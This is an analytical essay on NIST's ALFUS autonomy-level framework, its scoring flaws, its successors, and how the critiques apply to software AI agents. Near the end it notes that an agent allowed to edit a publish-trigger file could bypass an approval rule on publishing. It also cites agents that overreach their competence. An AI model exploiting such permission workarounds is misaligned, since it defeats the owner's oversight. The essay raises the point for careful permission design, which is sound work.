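To score a mission, an analyst breaks it into smaller and smaller tasks until each is simple enough to judge. The analyst chooses and weights the relevant metrics, then scores each of the smallest tasks. Averaging these scores gives scores for the larger tasks and eventually for the whole mission. The analyst does this separately for each axis.

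NIST illustrated the method with a mission to scout a route. One of the smallest tasks, moving to a position at a safe distance, scored 6 on one metric of mission complexity and 8 on another. The metrics had weights of 1 and 1.2, so the calculation was:

$$\frac{6 \times 1 + 8 \times 1.2}{2} = 7.8$$

This calculation divides by the number of metrics. An ordinary weighted average would divide by the sum of the weights, 2.2, and give about 7.1.

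If the task had scored a perfect 10 on both metrics, NIST's calculation would give 11 on a scale that stops at 10. Dividing by the sum of the weights would give 10. NIST's calculation can also give a result that is too low, because it counts irrelevant metrics, which NIST gave a weight of 0. If the metric with the score of 8 were irrelevant, dividing by 2 would give 3, although the only relevant score is 6. An analyst could avoid this by leaving irrelevant metrics out of the count.

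NIST asked whether the weights should add up to a fixed total but didn't settle the question. It also recommended using only weights of 0 and 1 until it had better guidelines, though its own example used a weight of 1.2.

The same averaging produces scores for larger tasks and then for the whole mission. Suppose the task of following another vehicle consists of moving to the safe position, which scores 7.1, and then two easier steps, which score 5 and 3. With equal weights, following scores about 5.0. If the other half of the mission scores 7, the whole mission scores 6.0. But a robot that can handle tasks only up to 6.0 would fail at the first step, which scores 7.1.

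NIST recognized that an average can mislead in this way. A robot that can't perceive its surroundings well can't carry out sophisticated tactics, however good its tactical software is. In such cases, NIST thought the lower score might be a better guide than the average.

Huang compared three ways to combine the metrics of mission complexity. An analyst can add them up and rescale the total to 10, take the lowest, or sort them into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, average each category and take the lowest average. Here is how the three methods would treat an invented robot with two scores in each category:

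| Category | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | 8, 6 | 7 |
| Orienting (making sense of what it observes) | 7, 5 | 6 |
| Deciding | 9, 7 | 8 |
| Acting | 3, 5 | 4 |

Adding and rescaling gives 6.25, taking the lowest score gives 3, and the mixed method gives 4. A buyer who saw only the 6.25 wouldn't know that the robot is bad at acting on its decisions. Huang warned that a good total could hide a serious weakness such as slow responses. Taking the lowest score prevents this, but he thought it would demand too much of developers and make machines expensive. The mixed method is a reasonable compromise, though Huang put a question mark after it.

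### Twelve minutes in an hour

Few commanders would want to read dozens of metrics, so NIST also summarized the levels in a table. This is a shortened version:

| Level | Missions | Environment | What people do | Interaction time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Several teams working together, planned entirely in real time | The most change, risk and uncertainty | Almost nothing | Near zero |
| 7–9 | Team missions with a lot of real-time planning | Complex, fast-changing and hostile | Set strategic goals and receive information | 6–35% |
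| 4–6 | Tasks for one vehicle with some real-time planning | Changing but simple | Set tactical goals and approve decisions | 36–65% |
| 1–3 | Tasks for part of a vehicle | Unchanging and simple | Make decisions and set waypoints | 66–95% |
| 0 | The simplest tasks | Unchanging and simple | Operate the machine by remote control | All the time |

Baker and Phillips (2025) pointed out in *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels* that the 11 levels are really five, because the table doesn't distinguish between levels in the same band. NIST left users to define the individual levels for their own programs.

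Suppose a scouting robot needs its operator for 12 minutes of a 60-minute mission. That is 20%, which puts the robot at levels 7–9 for human independence. At 30 minutes it would be at levels 4–6, and at 45 minutes at levels 1–3.

The operator's time and tasks may fall in different bands of the table. If the operator spends those 12 minutes approving the robot's decisions, the time fits levels 7–9, but approving decisions belongs to levels 4–6. NIST didn't provide a rule for such conflicts. An analyst could choose the lower band to be cautious, or score the two metrics separately and average them.

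The analyst also has to decide what counts as interaction. An operator might give instructions for 12 minutes and watch the video for the other 48. If watching counts, the interaction time is 100%. NIST suggested dividing the time into parts such as control and monitoring, but planned to investigate this later.

The timing of help also matters. A robot that needs 12 minutes of help at the start of an hour leaves its operator free for the next 48. A robot that needs one minute of help every five minutes needs the same total, but its operator can never leave for long. This is a good reason to include the frequency of interventions, as Huang did.

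NIST also outlined a way to set the levels without a stopwatch. It starts from the seven abilities in the working group's definition of autonomy: sensing, perceiving, analyzing, communicating, planning, making decisions and acting. The levels depend on how much of this work the machine does:

- **Remote control or teleoperation:** a person controls all of it from outside the machine.
- **Human lead:** a person controls more of it than the machine does.
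- **Shared:** both control about the same amount.
- **Machine lead:** the machine controls more of it than a person does.
- **Fully autonomous:** the machine does all of it.

NIST accepted that "about the same amount" could mean anything from 45% to 55%, or another range that suited the program. The contractors who managed Future Combat Systems used a similar set of five levels: remote control, teleoperation, human directed, human aided and autonomous. This approach avoids counting an operator who only watches as doing the work. But it is harder to measure how much of the "analyzing" a machine does than how long it communicates with its operator.

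### Only one axis is the "level of autonomy"

The working group changed its definition of "level of autonomy". In its 2004 terminology, NIST used the term for a combination of mission complexity, environmental difficulty and interaction with people. By 2007, the term referred only to human independence, and the other two axes provided context. In its 2008 terminology, NIST explicitly equated level of autonomy with human independence.

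The framework's name is misleading because an autonomy level, in the later documents, covers only one of the three axes. "Autonomy level 8" means that the machine needs little human input. The description of the whole machine is called its contextual autonomous capability.

The change also undermines the washing machine example. NIST repeated in 2007 that a washing machine doesn't have a high autonomy level just because it needs no help during a cycle. But if the level measures only human independence, mainly through interaction time, the washing machine's level is high, even though its mission and environment are simple. NIST came closer to saying this when it concluded that an ant and an unmanned system might have the same autonomy level number in completely different contexts.

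The narrower meaning lets an engineer report that a robot became more independent without implying that it can also do harder work. Under the 2004 definition, a higher level could have meant either. But this only helps if people also report the context, which they may leave out because a single number is easier to put on a chart.

### Why not add the three scores?

NIST considered combining the axes into one number but called the result "probably an over-simplified index". It illustrated the problem with three possible designs, which all have a total of 15:

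| Mission complexity | Environmental complexity | Human independence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| 7 | 2 | 6 | 15 |

The machine in the first row is average in every respect. The second does simple jobs with little help, such as patrolling a fixed route. The third does complex work in easy surroundings, such as coordinating deliveries inside a warehouse. Their ranking depends on the weights, as it did for the two factory inspection robots. There are 91 different combinations of whole-number scores from 0 to 10 that add up to 15.

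In an appendix, NIST still tried calculating a total. It converted the bands of levels into points, with 0 for level 0, 1 for levels 1–3, 2 for levels 4–6 and 3 for levels 7–9, and added the points for the three axes. It kept level 10 separate. All three designs get 6 points, so the total doesn't distinguish them either. A remotely controlled machine with no independence can also get 6 if it carries out very complex missions in very complex environments. NIST presented the system as a hypothesis and left open whether a total was useful.

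Separate scores are more useful than a total for matching a machine to a job. NIST proposed that the risk of a mission grows with the gap between what the mission requires and what the machine can do, on any of the three axes. Suppose an army needs a robot that scores at least 5 for its mission, 7 for its environment and 5 for independence, and a supplier offers one that scores 8, 4 and 6. The robot is three levels short on the environment, even though its total of 18 is higher than the requirement's total of 17. Its higher mission score doesn't make up for the shortfall, because extra skill at planning won't help it cross rubble.

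## Why was ALFUS little used?

Engineers adopted the ALFUS vocabulary but rarely published scores. The best-documented reason is that NIST never finished a method that two analysts could apply independently and get the same result. The framework's first customer, the Army's Future Combat Systems program, also ended in 2009, but the main scoring problems existed before then.

### The terms spread further than the scores

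In 2007, NIST listed documents that had adopted, cited or otherwise used its 2004 terminology. The list included two ASTM International standards, one of them a vocabulary for search and rescue robots, and a Pentagon safety guide for people buying unmanned systems. Because a passing citation was enough for inclusion, the list shows that the terms were known, but not how much anyone relied on them.

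Published uses of the scoring are much harder to find, and some came from people close to the project. George McWilliams, who had contributed to the framework, and his colleagues presented an evaluation of recent ground vehicles in a session on ALFUS at NIST's *Performance Metrics for Intelligent Systems Workshop* (2007). *Synthetic Ground Truth Generation for Evaluating Generative Policy Models* (2019) applied the levels to artificial data, using the system of 0 to 3 points per axis that NIST had offered only as a hypothesis. The fullest application to real machines is a set of drone tests at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, published in 2022 and 2023, for which the researchers had to invent much of the scoring.

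Military programs may have used ALFUS in requirements they never published, so the public record could understate its use. But according to *A framework for predicting the mission-specific performance of autonomous unmanned systems* (Durst, Gray and colleagues, 2014), the field had not validated and adopted any single measure of autonomy, whether ALFUS or a rival. Durst and Gray worked at the Army's Engineer Research and Development Center, where they would probably have heard of a successful measure.

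### What 17 workshops left open

NIST acknowledged that participants still had many new ideas about what the metrics should be and that easy-to-use scales were a high priority for future work. Operator workload, for example, had a scale of low, medium and high, but the group hadn't set the boundaries between those levels.

The mission and environment axes also overlapped. If a robot has to search a pile of rubble, the rubble is part of its environment, but getting through it is part of the mission. An analyst who counts the rubble on both axes will give the robot more credit than one who counts it once. The group considered merging the axes but kept them separate, without agreeing on a rule for such cases. It also couldn't agree whether a mission's complexity depends on who performs it. Some participants thought people and robots would divide the same job into different tasks, while others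 replied that the job's requirements stay the same.

Another open question was whether scores should be absolute or relative to a type of machine. NIST asked, for example, whether a ground vehicle should lose points because it can't fly. Scoring each type separately avoids this problem but requires defining the types, and NIST listed at least five ways to do that, including by size, mission and program. It concluded that comparisons between programs "might or might not be feasible". That doubt mattered because one purpose of the framework was to let people compare new machines methodically.

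**How the mission was broken into tasks** could change the score too. NIST's *ALFUS Workshop #5 Notes and Discussions* (2004) records the concern that this breakdown "could be arbitrary". By 2007, NIST had guidelines, such as giving each task a clear start and finish and using divisions familiar to people who do the work. But the breakdown still depended partly on what each machine could do.

Suppose a mission consists of a hard task that scores 8 for complexity and an easy one that scores 2. With equal weights, the mission scores 5. If the analyst lists the easy task as three separate steps, each scoring 2, the result changes:

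$$\frac{8 + 2 + 2 + 2}{4} = 3.5$$

Splitting the hard task into three steps that each score 8 gives 6.5 instead, a change of three points on a ten-point scale for the same mission. The analyst could prevent this by averaging the three steps first and counting them as one task, but would then have to decide which steps belong together. A supplier who wanted a high score would have an incentive to divide up the hard parts.

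**The amount of work** was another obstacle. NIST wondered whether rating a whole machine would mean breaking down its every mission in every environment it might encounter, which would take "an enormous amount of effort". For example, a hypothetical robot with 10 missions of 20 basic tasks each, working in 12 environments and rated on 20 metrics, would need 48,000 scores. A software update could make many of them out of date.

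Software could have done the arithmetic, and Huang, Pavek and colleagues (2005) described a spreadsheet tool that the group was building. Two years later, NIST had put updates on hold until people agreed on the metrics. NIST also hadn't investigated how much a small change in the inputs would alter the score. A buyer would need to know this before choosing a robot that scored 6.2 over one that scored 5.9.

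A committee could close some of these gaps by choosing a set of weights or a cutoff for "high" workload. The breakdown and the workload of testing are harder to address because they would remain even if everyone used the same scales.

### Did the Army's cancellation kill it?

ALFUS's original problem predates the Pentagon's cancellation of Future Combat Systems in 2009. NIST had described the gaps in December 2007, and by January 2008 the working group had become an SAE committee, so its existence no longer depended on one Army program. The cancellation did remove a large potential user, and it may have left nobody with a pressing reason to pay for the unfinished work.

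The program may also have needed ALFUS less than its role as first customer suggests. Its contractors already had a chart of autonomy levels when they first attended a workshop, in May 2004. They wanted to make the chart easier to measure and test, and to extend it beyond driving to tactical behavior. Participants decided that ALFUS should offer the contractors metrics and a process rather than specifications or constraints. NIST also recorded plans for an "exit strategy" from the collaboration, five years before the cancellation.

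The five levels the contractors later presented didn't require the long lists of metrics, so the framework's most important customer showed most interest in the part that looked like an ordinary scale.

Other organizations, including the Army Science Board, had their own scales, according to the NIST report on the first workshop. At the May 2004 meeting, the UCAR program presented its use of the Air Force levels, and participants noted that some programs might already have autonomy levels in their contracts. A manager of such a program would have had to renegotiate the contract to adopt ALFUS, which is a good reason not to switch. But no manager is on record as rejecting ALFUS for this reason, so competition from older scales is a plausible but undocumented cause.

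Another plausible reason is that people preferred simpler scales. A factory manager can read a short list of levels in a minute, whereas an ALFUS evaluation starts with a task analysis. People kept publishing short lists after 2007, including the Pentagon guidebook's three levels and Heather Penney's five grades for groups of aircraft functions. RoboticLab's *Autonomy levels* reproduces a 2019 drone scale by Drone Industry Insights, with six levels from full remote control to full autonomy. Even Elena Messina, one of the three NIST researchers named on the cover of the 2007 framework, later recommended a set of levels for industrial ground vehicles in Bostelman and Messina's *A-UGV Capabilities*.

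### Reasons from people who built something else

NIST's list of gaps shows that the problems existed, but not that they discouraged anyone from using ALFUS. Better evidence for that comes from engineers who explained why they wanted another method.

*A Non-Contextual Model for Evaluating the Autonomy Level* (2011) objected that existing models required extensive testing in realistic operations and gave a result for only one mission and environment. An Army office that had tested a robot on desert roads would therefore have to repeat the "enormous" effort for a forest.

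RoboticLab lists five things that ALFUS doesn't provide: a standard way to break down tasks, a way to test all of them, a way to handle metrics that affect one another, standard scoring scales, and a way to combine the metrics into a final level. It adds that without standard scales, the results will depend on each company's own criteria. The list is so close to NIST's own that it adds little independent evidence, but it shows that these gaps were still the usual explanation for why ALFUS was little used.

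The most useful criticism comes from people who tried to apply the framework. Donald, Gavriel and colleagues (2023), in *Contextual Autonomy Evaluation of Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Subterranean Environments*, praised its theoretical basis but found no simple way to use it on real machines. They pointed out that ALFUS describes surroundings on a range from a "simple environment" to an "extreme environment", which leaves a lot to the analyst's judgment. They also complained that most available systems, if not all, couldn't reach the upper levels. That complaint is weaker, because a scale can still distinguish today's machines if its lower levels are clear, though those of ALFUS weren't.

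### Test the parts, or predict the mission

The Army researchers tried two ways around these problems. The first, non-contextual autonomy potential, leaves out the mission and the environment. *Development of a non-contextual model for determining the autonomy level* (Durst, Gray and Trentini, 2013) describes how engineers test each part of a machine's architecture during development and combine the results into a single number on a scale from fully non-autonomous to fully autonomous.

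This is much less work. If a robot has 20 components, an engineer runs 20 sets of tests once, instead of repeating them for every mission and place. It also gives a result before anyone sends the robot out. The disadvantage is that a sensor that detects every obstacle in a laboratory may miss most of them in a dust storm, and the buyer couldn't tell that from the number.

The model also separates autonomy from success. RoboticLab explains that a machine that fails its mission completely without help has the same autonomy level as one that succeeds. An unsupervised supply truck that drives into a ditch is therefore as autonomous as one that reaches the depot. This definition is consistent and prevents people from treating a high level as a sign of quality, but it doesn't help a commander decide which of the two trucks to send.

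The second method, mission performance potential, was meant to answer that question. It predicts the best performance a machine could achieve on a given mission at a given level of autonomy. Unlike the old development charts, it assumes that performance can fall as autonomy rises and that the same machine can do well on one mission and badly on another.

For example, suppose a drone has to keep its camera on a moving truck, and the predicted maximum time with the truck in view is 60% under remote control, 90% when an operator corrects the tracking software, and 75% when the software works alone. A planner using these figures would have an operator correct the software, whereas a planner who assumed that more autonomy was better would let the software work alone. Durst and colleagues calculated the measure for a real drone on a target-tracking mission and compared it with field tests. This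 is a start, but testing one drone on one type of mission can't show that the predictions would hold for a ground robot or a search mission.

Donald and colleagues objected that predicting a machine's maximum performance doesn't show users how it usually performs. A drone that could at best keep a truck in view for 90% of the time might manage only 50% on an ordinary day. So they returned to the three ALFUS axes and scored drones on their performance in tests.

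### Seven drones indoors

In the Army-funded study, researchers tested seven small commercial drones, which they labeled A to G to hide the makers' identities. The drones flew figure-eights, passed through corridors, shafts, doors and windows, took off and landed on sloping surfaces near obstructions, and inspected a room covered with eye-chart symbols.

The researchers combined the measurements with fuzzy logic, in which a measurement can belong partly to two categories. A light level of 225 lux, for example, counts as one-third "low" and one-half "medium". This prevents the score from jumping when a reading crosses a line, and it lets pilots express their judgment in ordinary words, such as "if the mission is hard and the environment is moderate, the result is good". Each rule has an output from 0 for "very bad" to 1 for "very good", and the score is the average of the outputs, weighted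 by how well each rule fits:

$$s = \frac{\sum w_i z_i}{\sum w_i}$$

Here, *z* is a rule's output and *w* is how well the rule fits. Suppose a flight counts fully as a high-complexity mission, and its environment is half medium and half high. The two rules that apply output 0.75 and 1, so the score is 0.875.

The overall score is the geometric mean of a drone's test scores, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* scores. One bad result lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

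| Drone | Overall | Tests scored | Endurance | Room inspection | Corridors | Openings | Takeoff | Landing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.95 | 2 | – | – | – | – | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| C | 0.92 | 4 | – | – | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| E | 0.87 | 5 | – | 0.85 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| A | 0.85 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.82 | 6 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
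| G | 0.80 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.77 | 4 | 0.65 | 0.75 | – | – | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The separate tests give a buyer useful information. Drone E did as well as any other at openings but had the worst score in corridors, where a pilot has to avoid the walls for longer. Drones that scored well on endurance didn't reliably do well at inspecting rooms.

The overall ranking is misleading, though, because some drones were unavailable for some tests. Drone F came first after only two tests, and drone A came fourth after six. All three drones ranked above A have no endurance score, and endurance was A's worst test. If each pair is compared only on the tests that both flew, A beats all three:

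| Compared with | Shared tests | A's score | Other drone's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| E | 5 | 0.95 | 0.87 |
| F | 2 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

Donald and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't fully evaluate a drone with a missing test, and attributed drone A's fourth place to its endurance and room inspection results. But they presented the overall score as a guide to which drone was likely to provide the most autonomy. A buyer who followed that score would have chosen F over A because of tests that F did not undergo.

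More fundamentally, the study hardly measured autonomy. Because they lacked data, the researchers gave every drone the lowest score for human independence, full teleoperation, in every test. The final rules used only mission and environmental complexity. A drone's stabilization software may have raised its score by making it easier to fly, but a skilled pilot could have done the same. The later ALFUS documents define the level of autonomy as human independence alone, so by that definition all seven drones had the same level.

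The study solved part of the practical problem by replacing vague descriptions with measurable quantities, such as corridor width and number of crashes, and by scoring fixed tests instead of breaking down whole missions. But the researchers designed separate rules for each type of test, and users can change them, so two laboratories could easily produce scores that aren't comparable. For future work, the researchers proposed predicting performance on a mission by dividing it into basic tasks, such as takeoff and room clearing, and letting the user choose the weights. This would bring back two old difficulties, dividing up missions and choosing weights.

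### Has anything replaced it?

None of the successors seems to have spread much beyond the groups that developed them. The non-contextual method did reach at least one other laboratory, since the Lowell team used a version of it on the same seven drones before trying the ALFUS axes. The team also included its approach in the *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), which defines a score from 0 to 1 for each axis and a combined score. Other laboratories can follow the handbook's test procedures, so this version has a better chance of spreading than a formula in a conference paper.

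The axes still overlap in the new version. The *DECISIVE Benchmarking Data Report* defines human independence as how little a drone needs its operator, but it also gives drones higher scores on that axis if they can do harder tasks. A drone that does hard tasks under constant control could therefore gain points for independence.

Researchers keep citing ALFUS and proposing something new. *Autonomous Cooperative Levels of Multiple-Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2024) describes the framework as earlier work before presenting levels for teams of different vehicles. *A Measure for Level of Autonomy Based on Observable System Behavior* (2024) says existing measures can be applied only while designing or testing a machine, and outlines one based on the machine's observable behavior. One intended use is defense against other countries' autonomous systems. An army that spots an unfamiliar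 drone can't test its components or ask its operator how often they intervene, so the ALFUS metrics and the existing methods that followed would be little help.

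## Do these critiques apply to software AI agents?

Most of the critiques apply to software AI agents, because they concern delegation in general rather than robots. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task through many steps using tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent's basic cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. A coding agent might read a bug report, change a file and run the tests, then try a different change if the tests fail.

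### Which critiques need a robot?

ALFUS is more specific to robots than the other critiques are, because many of its environmental metrics concern terrain and weather. Software agents' environments also vary in difficulty. For example, a large program without tests is riskier to change than a small one with good tests. But an analyst would have to write new metrics to measure that difficulty.

The Defense Science Board's worries about lost radio links apply only partly to software agents. An aircraft has to keep flying when nobody can reach it, whereas a coding agent can usually stop without damaging anything.

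The remaining critiques would apply even to a human assistant. The assistant might be free to answer letters but have to ask before signing checks, and could waste time on work the employer had already done.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, kept a ranked list but defined each level by the user's role:

- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans the work, and the agent helps on request.
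- **Level 2, collaborator:** both plan and carry out tasks, and the user can take over at any point.
- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent does most of the planning and work, and asks the user for expertise and preferences.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch, but has no other control.

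Feng and colleagues defined autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement. To separate autonomy from capability, they described one agent at all five levels, with the same model, the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. At level 3 the agent might ask what the user wants from the report. At level 4 it chooses a format itself and asks only for confirmation.

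This is close to what Bradshaw and colleagues called self-directedness. Feng and colleagues also gave an example similar to NIST's washing machine, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision. They rated it high in autonomy but low in "agency", their term for the capacity to act intentionally, because having few tools limits that capacity.

"Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents" proposes that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a particular set of tools and a particular environment, and would have to be renewed if either changed. This partly answers the objection that a machine's autonomy rating for one job shouldn't be applied to another.

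Their proposed test is less convincing because it measures how much help an agent needs, which is its self-sufficiency. An evaluator first runs the agent without a user, then adds more user involvement in each round until the agent reaches a set success rate. An agent that succeeds alone counts as level 5. Suppose a developer designs a capable agent to consult its user, but the agent carries on if nobody answers. It could pass the first round and count as level 5, even though the developer designed it for level 3.

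### Profiles with four or eight dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, instead gave each agent a profile with four scores. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction or control. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its environment, adjusted for how consequential that environment is. The other two are the complexity of the goals it can pursue and its generality, meaning the range of tasks it can do. Each score runs from 0 to 5, and they applied the scheme to four older systems:

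| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Only three of the six pairs among AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude and Waymo have a clear ranking. Claude scores at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and Waymo scores higher than AlphaGo on every dimension. Waymo has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude but less generality, so their order depends on how the dimensions are weighted.

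Each score in the profiles still combines a lot of information. An agent with limited powers in the physical world gets a 3 for efficacy, and so does one with moderate powers that acts only through people. The autonomy levels also mix ability with supervision. Level 2 describes an agent that can automate a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take control, but it doesn't specify whether the agent needs that person or the rules require one.

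Porter, Calinescu and colleagues (2025) used eight dimensions in *INSYTE*, covering a system's design, what it does, its environment and its independence from people. They objected that a single level can understate risk, because a system with a low level may still be hard to control if its environment changes quickly. They also criticized Kasirzadeh and Gabriel for treating freedom from intervention and freedom from oversight as the same thing. For example, a system might rarely need anyone to step in, even though the law requires someone to watch it constantly.

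That distinction is useful, but Porter and colleagues combined ability and permission in their score for independence from intervention. The score measures how far a system "can, and is intended to" work without a person stepping in, so an agent that could work alone but has orders to ask first has no obvious place on the scale. The framework has this gap even though its six levels on each of eight dimensions allow about 1.7 million different profiles.

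### Who had read the earlier work?

Feng and colleagues cited two works on robot autonomy, including the taxonomy by Kim and colleagues, but not Sheridan, the Defense Science Board or Bradshaw. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapted their autonomy levels from the car industry's scale and cited a 2016 review of automation levels, but not the Board, ALFUS or Bradshaw.

Both groups therefore seem to have reached their distinctions without drawing on the defense and robotics critiques. This is better evidence that the distinctions are useful than the agreement between the Board and the "myths" paper, because the Board and that paper shared an author. The two groups weren't fully independent of each other, though, since both cited a paper by Morris and colleagues on levels of artificial general intelligence. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes that paper as treating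 autonomy as a separate choice about deployment.

Other researchers knew the older literature. Porter and colleagues discussed ALFUS and Parasuraman and colleagues' four-stage model. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces autonomy levels back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on an undersea arm, then adopts the five user roles from Feng and colleagues. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) derives five levels from four kinds of authority and maps them onto Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels.

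Some of the newest work makes the distinction between ability and permission explicit. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) names it in the title and still uses autonomy levels in its framework. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* separates an agent's "action space" (the tools, permissions and systems available to it) from its autonomy (how independently it acts). So researchers have mostly kept levels for software agents while accepting that a level describes only part of an agent.

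### Do ability and permission come apart in use?

Anthropic studied how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users have to approve each action, but they can switch on automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

New and experienced users can choose the same models, so model ability is unlikely to explain all of this difference. Some of it may come from better models, because users gained experience while Anthropic was releasing new ones. People who kept using the tool for 750 sessions may also have been more trusting from the start. But permission can change without any change in ability, since one user can turn off the default setting while another leaves it on.

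Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. (A turn is the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Anthropic interpreted this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. A scale based on approvals would show this shift only as a loss of human control.

Anthropic went further, claiming that models could handle more autonomy than they exercised. Its evidence included turn length at the 99.9th percentile, which grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The growth was smooth across model releases, which suggests that user trust and product changes contributed. The median turn lasted only about 45 seconds.

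For comparison, the evaluation organization METR had estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic noted that this figure is the time a person would need. A model that worked ten times as fast would finish a five-hour task in 30 minutes, and the apparent gap between five hours and 45 minutes would disappear. A 50% success rate is also a poor reason to stop checking the work.

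This claim resembles the argument that NASA relied too little on its Mars rovers and has the same weakness. The data show that users gave agents different amounts of freedom, but not what would have happened with more. Among Anthropic's staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. This is encouraging, but because ability and freedom changed together, the figures can't show how much freedom was right.

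Over-trust also occurs with software agents. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run system commands and manage files on their own, but they couldn't reliably recognize when a task exceeded their competence. *Agents of Chaos* places them at level 2 of Mirsky's six-level scale, where a level 3 agent can recognize such a situation and hand control to a person. In the diagram by Bradshaw and colleagues, an agent like this has more self-directedness than self-sufficiency.

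Anthropic also used Claude to score nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) for autonomy and risk on scales of 1 to 10. Routine checks of whether a system was working averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* recommends stricter controls at higher autonomy levels, but a rule based only on autonomy would restrict the routine checks more than the retrieval of medical records.

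### A coding agent that has to ask before publishing

The concurrency argument applies to any job in which different functions follow different rules, including a coding agent's. For example, an agent that maintains a company's website might edit files freely on its own copy of the site but need approval to publish changes.

| Function | Who controls it | Nearest level on Sheridan and Verplank's list |
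|---|---|---|
| Reading files and documentation | The agent reads what it wants and explains itself only if asked | 8 |
| Editing its own copy | The agent makes changes and reports them afterward | 7 |
| Publishing | The agent prepares a release and waits for approval | 5 |
| Choosing a design for a new page | The agent recommends one, which the user may ignore | 3 |
| Setting prices | The user does it alone | 1 |

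While the agent waits for approval to publish one repair, it can start editing files for the next, so it is at level 5 for publishing and level 7 for editing at the same time. Averaging the two levels would be as meaningless as it was for the drone.

The scale by Feng and colleagues better accommodates an agent that works alone except for actions its user has marked for approval. Such an agent fits level 4, whose definition allows different rules for different actions. But the label doesn't specify which actions need approval. If an agent has six kinds of action, each either free or subject to approval, there are 64 possible arrangements. The 62 that include both free actions and actions needing approval could all count as level 4. An agent that needs permission only to publish could therefore have the same level as one that can publish freely but needs permission to read a file.

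Autonomy levels work better when they describe one function at a time. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) describes an experiment with an agent that wrote messages for people. Depending on the setting, the agent sent messages only after approval, sent them automatically unless they might contain sensitive information, or always sent them automatically. The settings have a clear order because each lets the agent automatically send everything the previous one did, and more.

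In software, unlike in the drone example, permission for one function can let an agent bypass a limit on another. Many websites publish automatically when a certain file changes, so an agent that may edit that file in the shared project can also publish, regardless of the rule about publishing. A designer who assigns levels function by function therefore has to check for such workarounds.

### What has changed since 2012?

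As of late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and many can work together in large teams. Users can also give them new permissions instantly and new tools almost as fast, whereas giving a drone a new sensor took much longer.

In one respect, ability and permission are harder to separate for software agents. A password for the customer database lets an agent read the records and usually implies permission to do so, but it doesn't make the agent any better at interpreting them. An engineer reviewing an agent should therefore ask about skill, access and permission separately.

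*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends permissions much more specific than a level. Each would name the resource, the allowed operation, any limits, an expiry time and the approval required. For example, the website's owner might let the agent publish editor-approved changes to the help pages until 6 p.m. If the agent passed part of the job to another agent, the second agent could receive no more authority than the owner had intended to give. The owner would also need a way to withdraw the permission during the work.

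These changes make it harder to defend the Board's claim that people supervise every autonomous system to some degree. Anthropic found that 73% of tool calls appeared to involve a person in some way, which leaves 27% with no visible involvement. The true share without a person could be higher, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, or lower, because customers may review the results somewhere Anthropic can't see. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, but in a sample of nearly a million that is about 8,000 actions.

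People were also less involved in harder work. They had some part in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of steps. Anthropic later reported that Claude Code users spent an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, and few people could read everything an agent does in that time.

Whether any software agent is fully autonomous yet depends on how little supervision it must have to qualify, as with the Navy's undersea vehicles. Even level 5 on the scale by Feng and colleagues includes an off switch. They gave two examples of agents at that level, including Voyager, which plays the video game Minecraft. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), by contrast, describes fully autonomous agents as not yet in operation.

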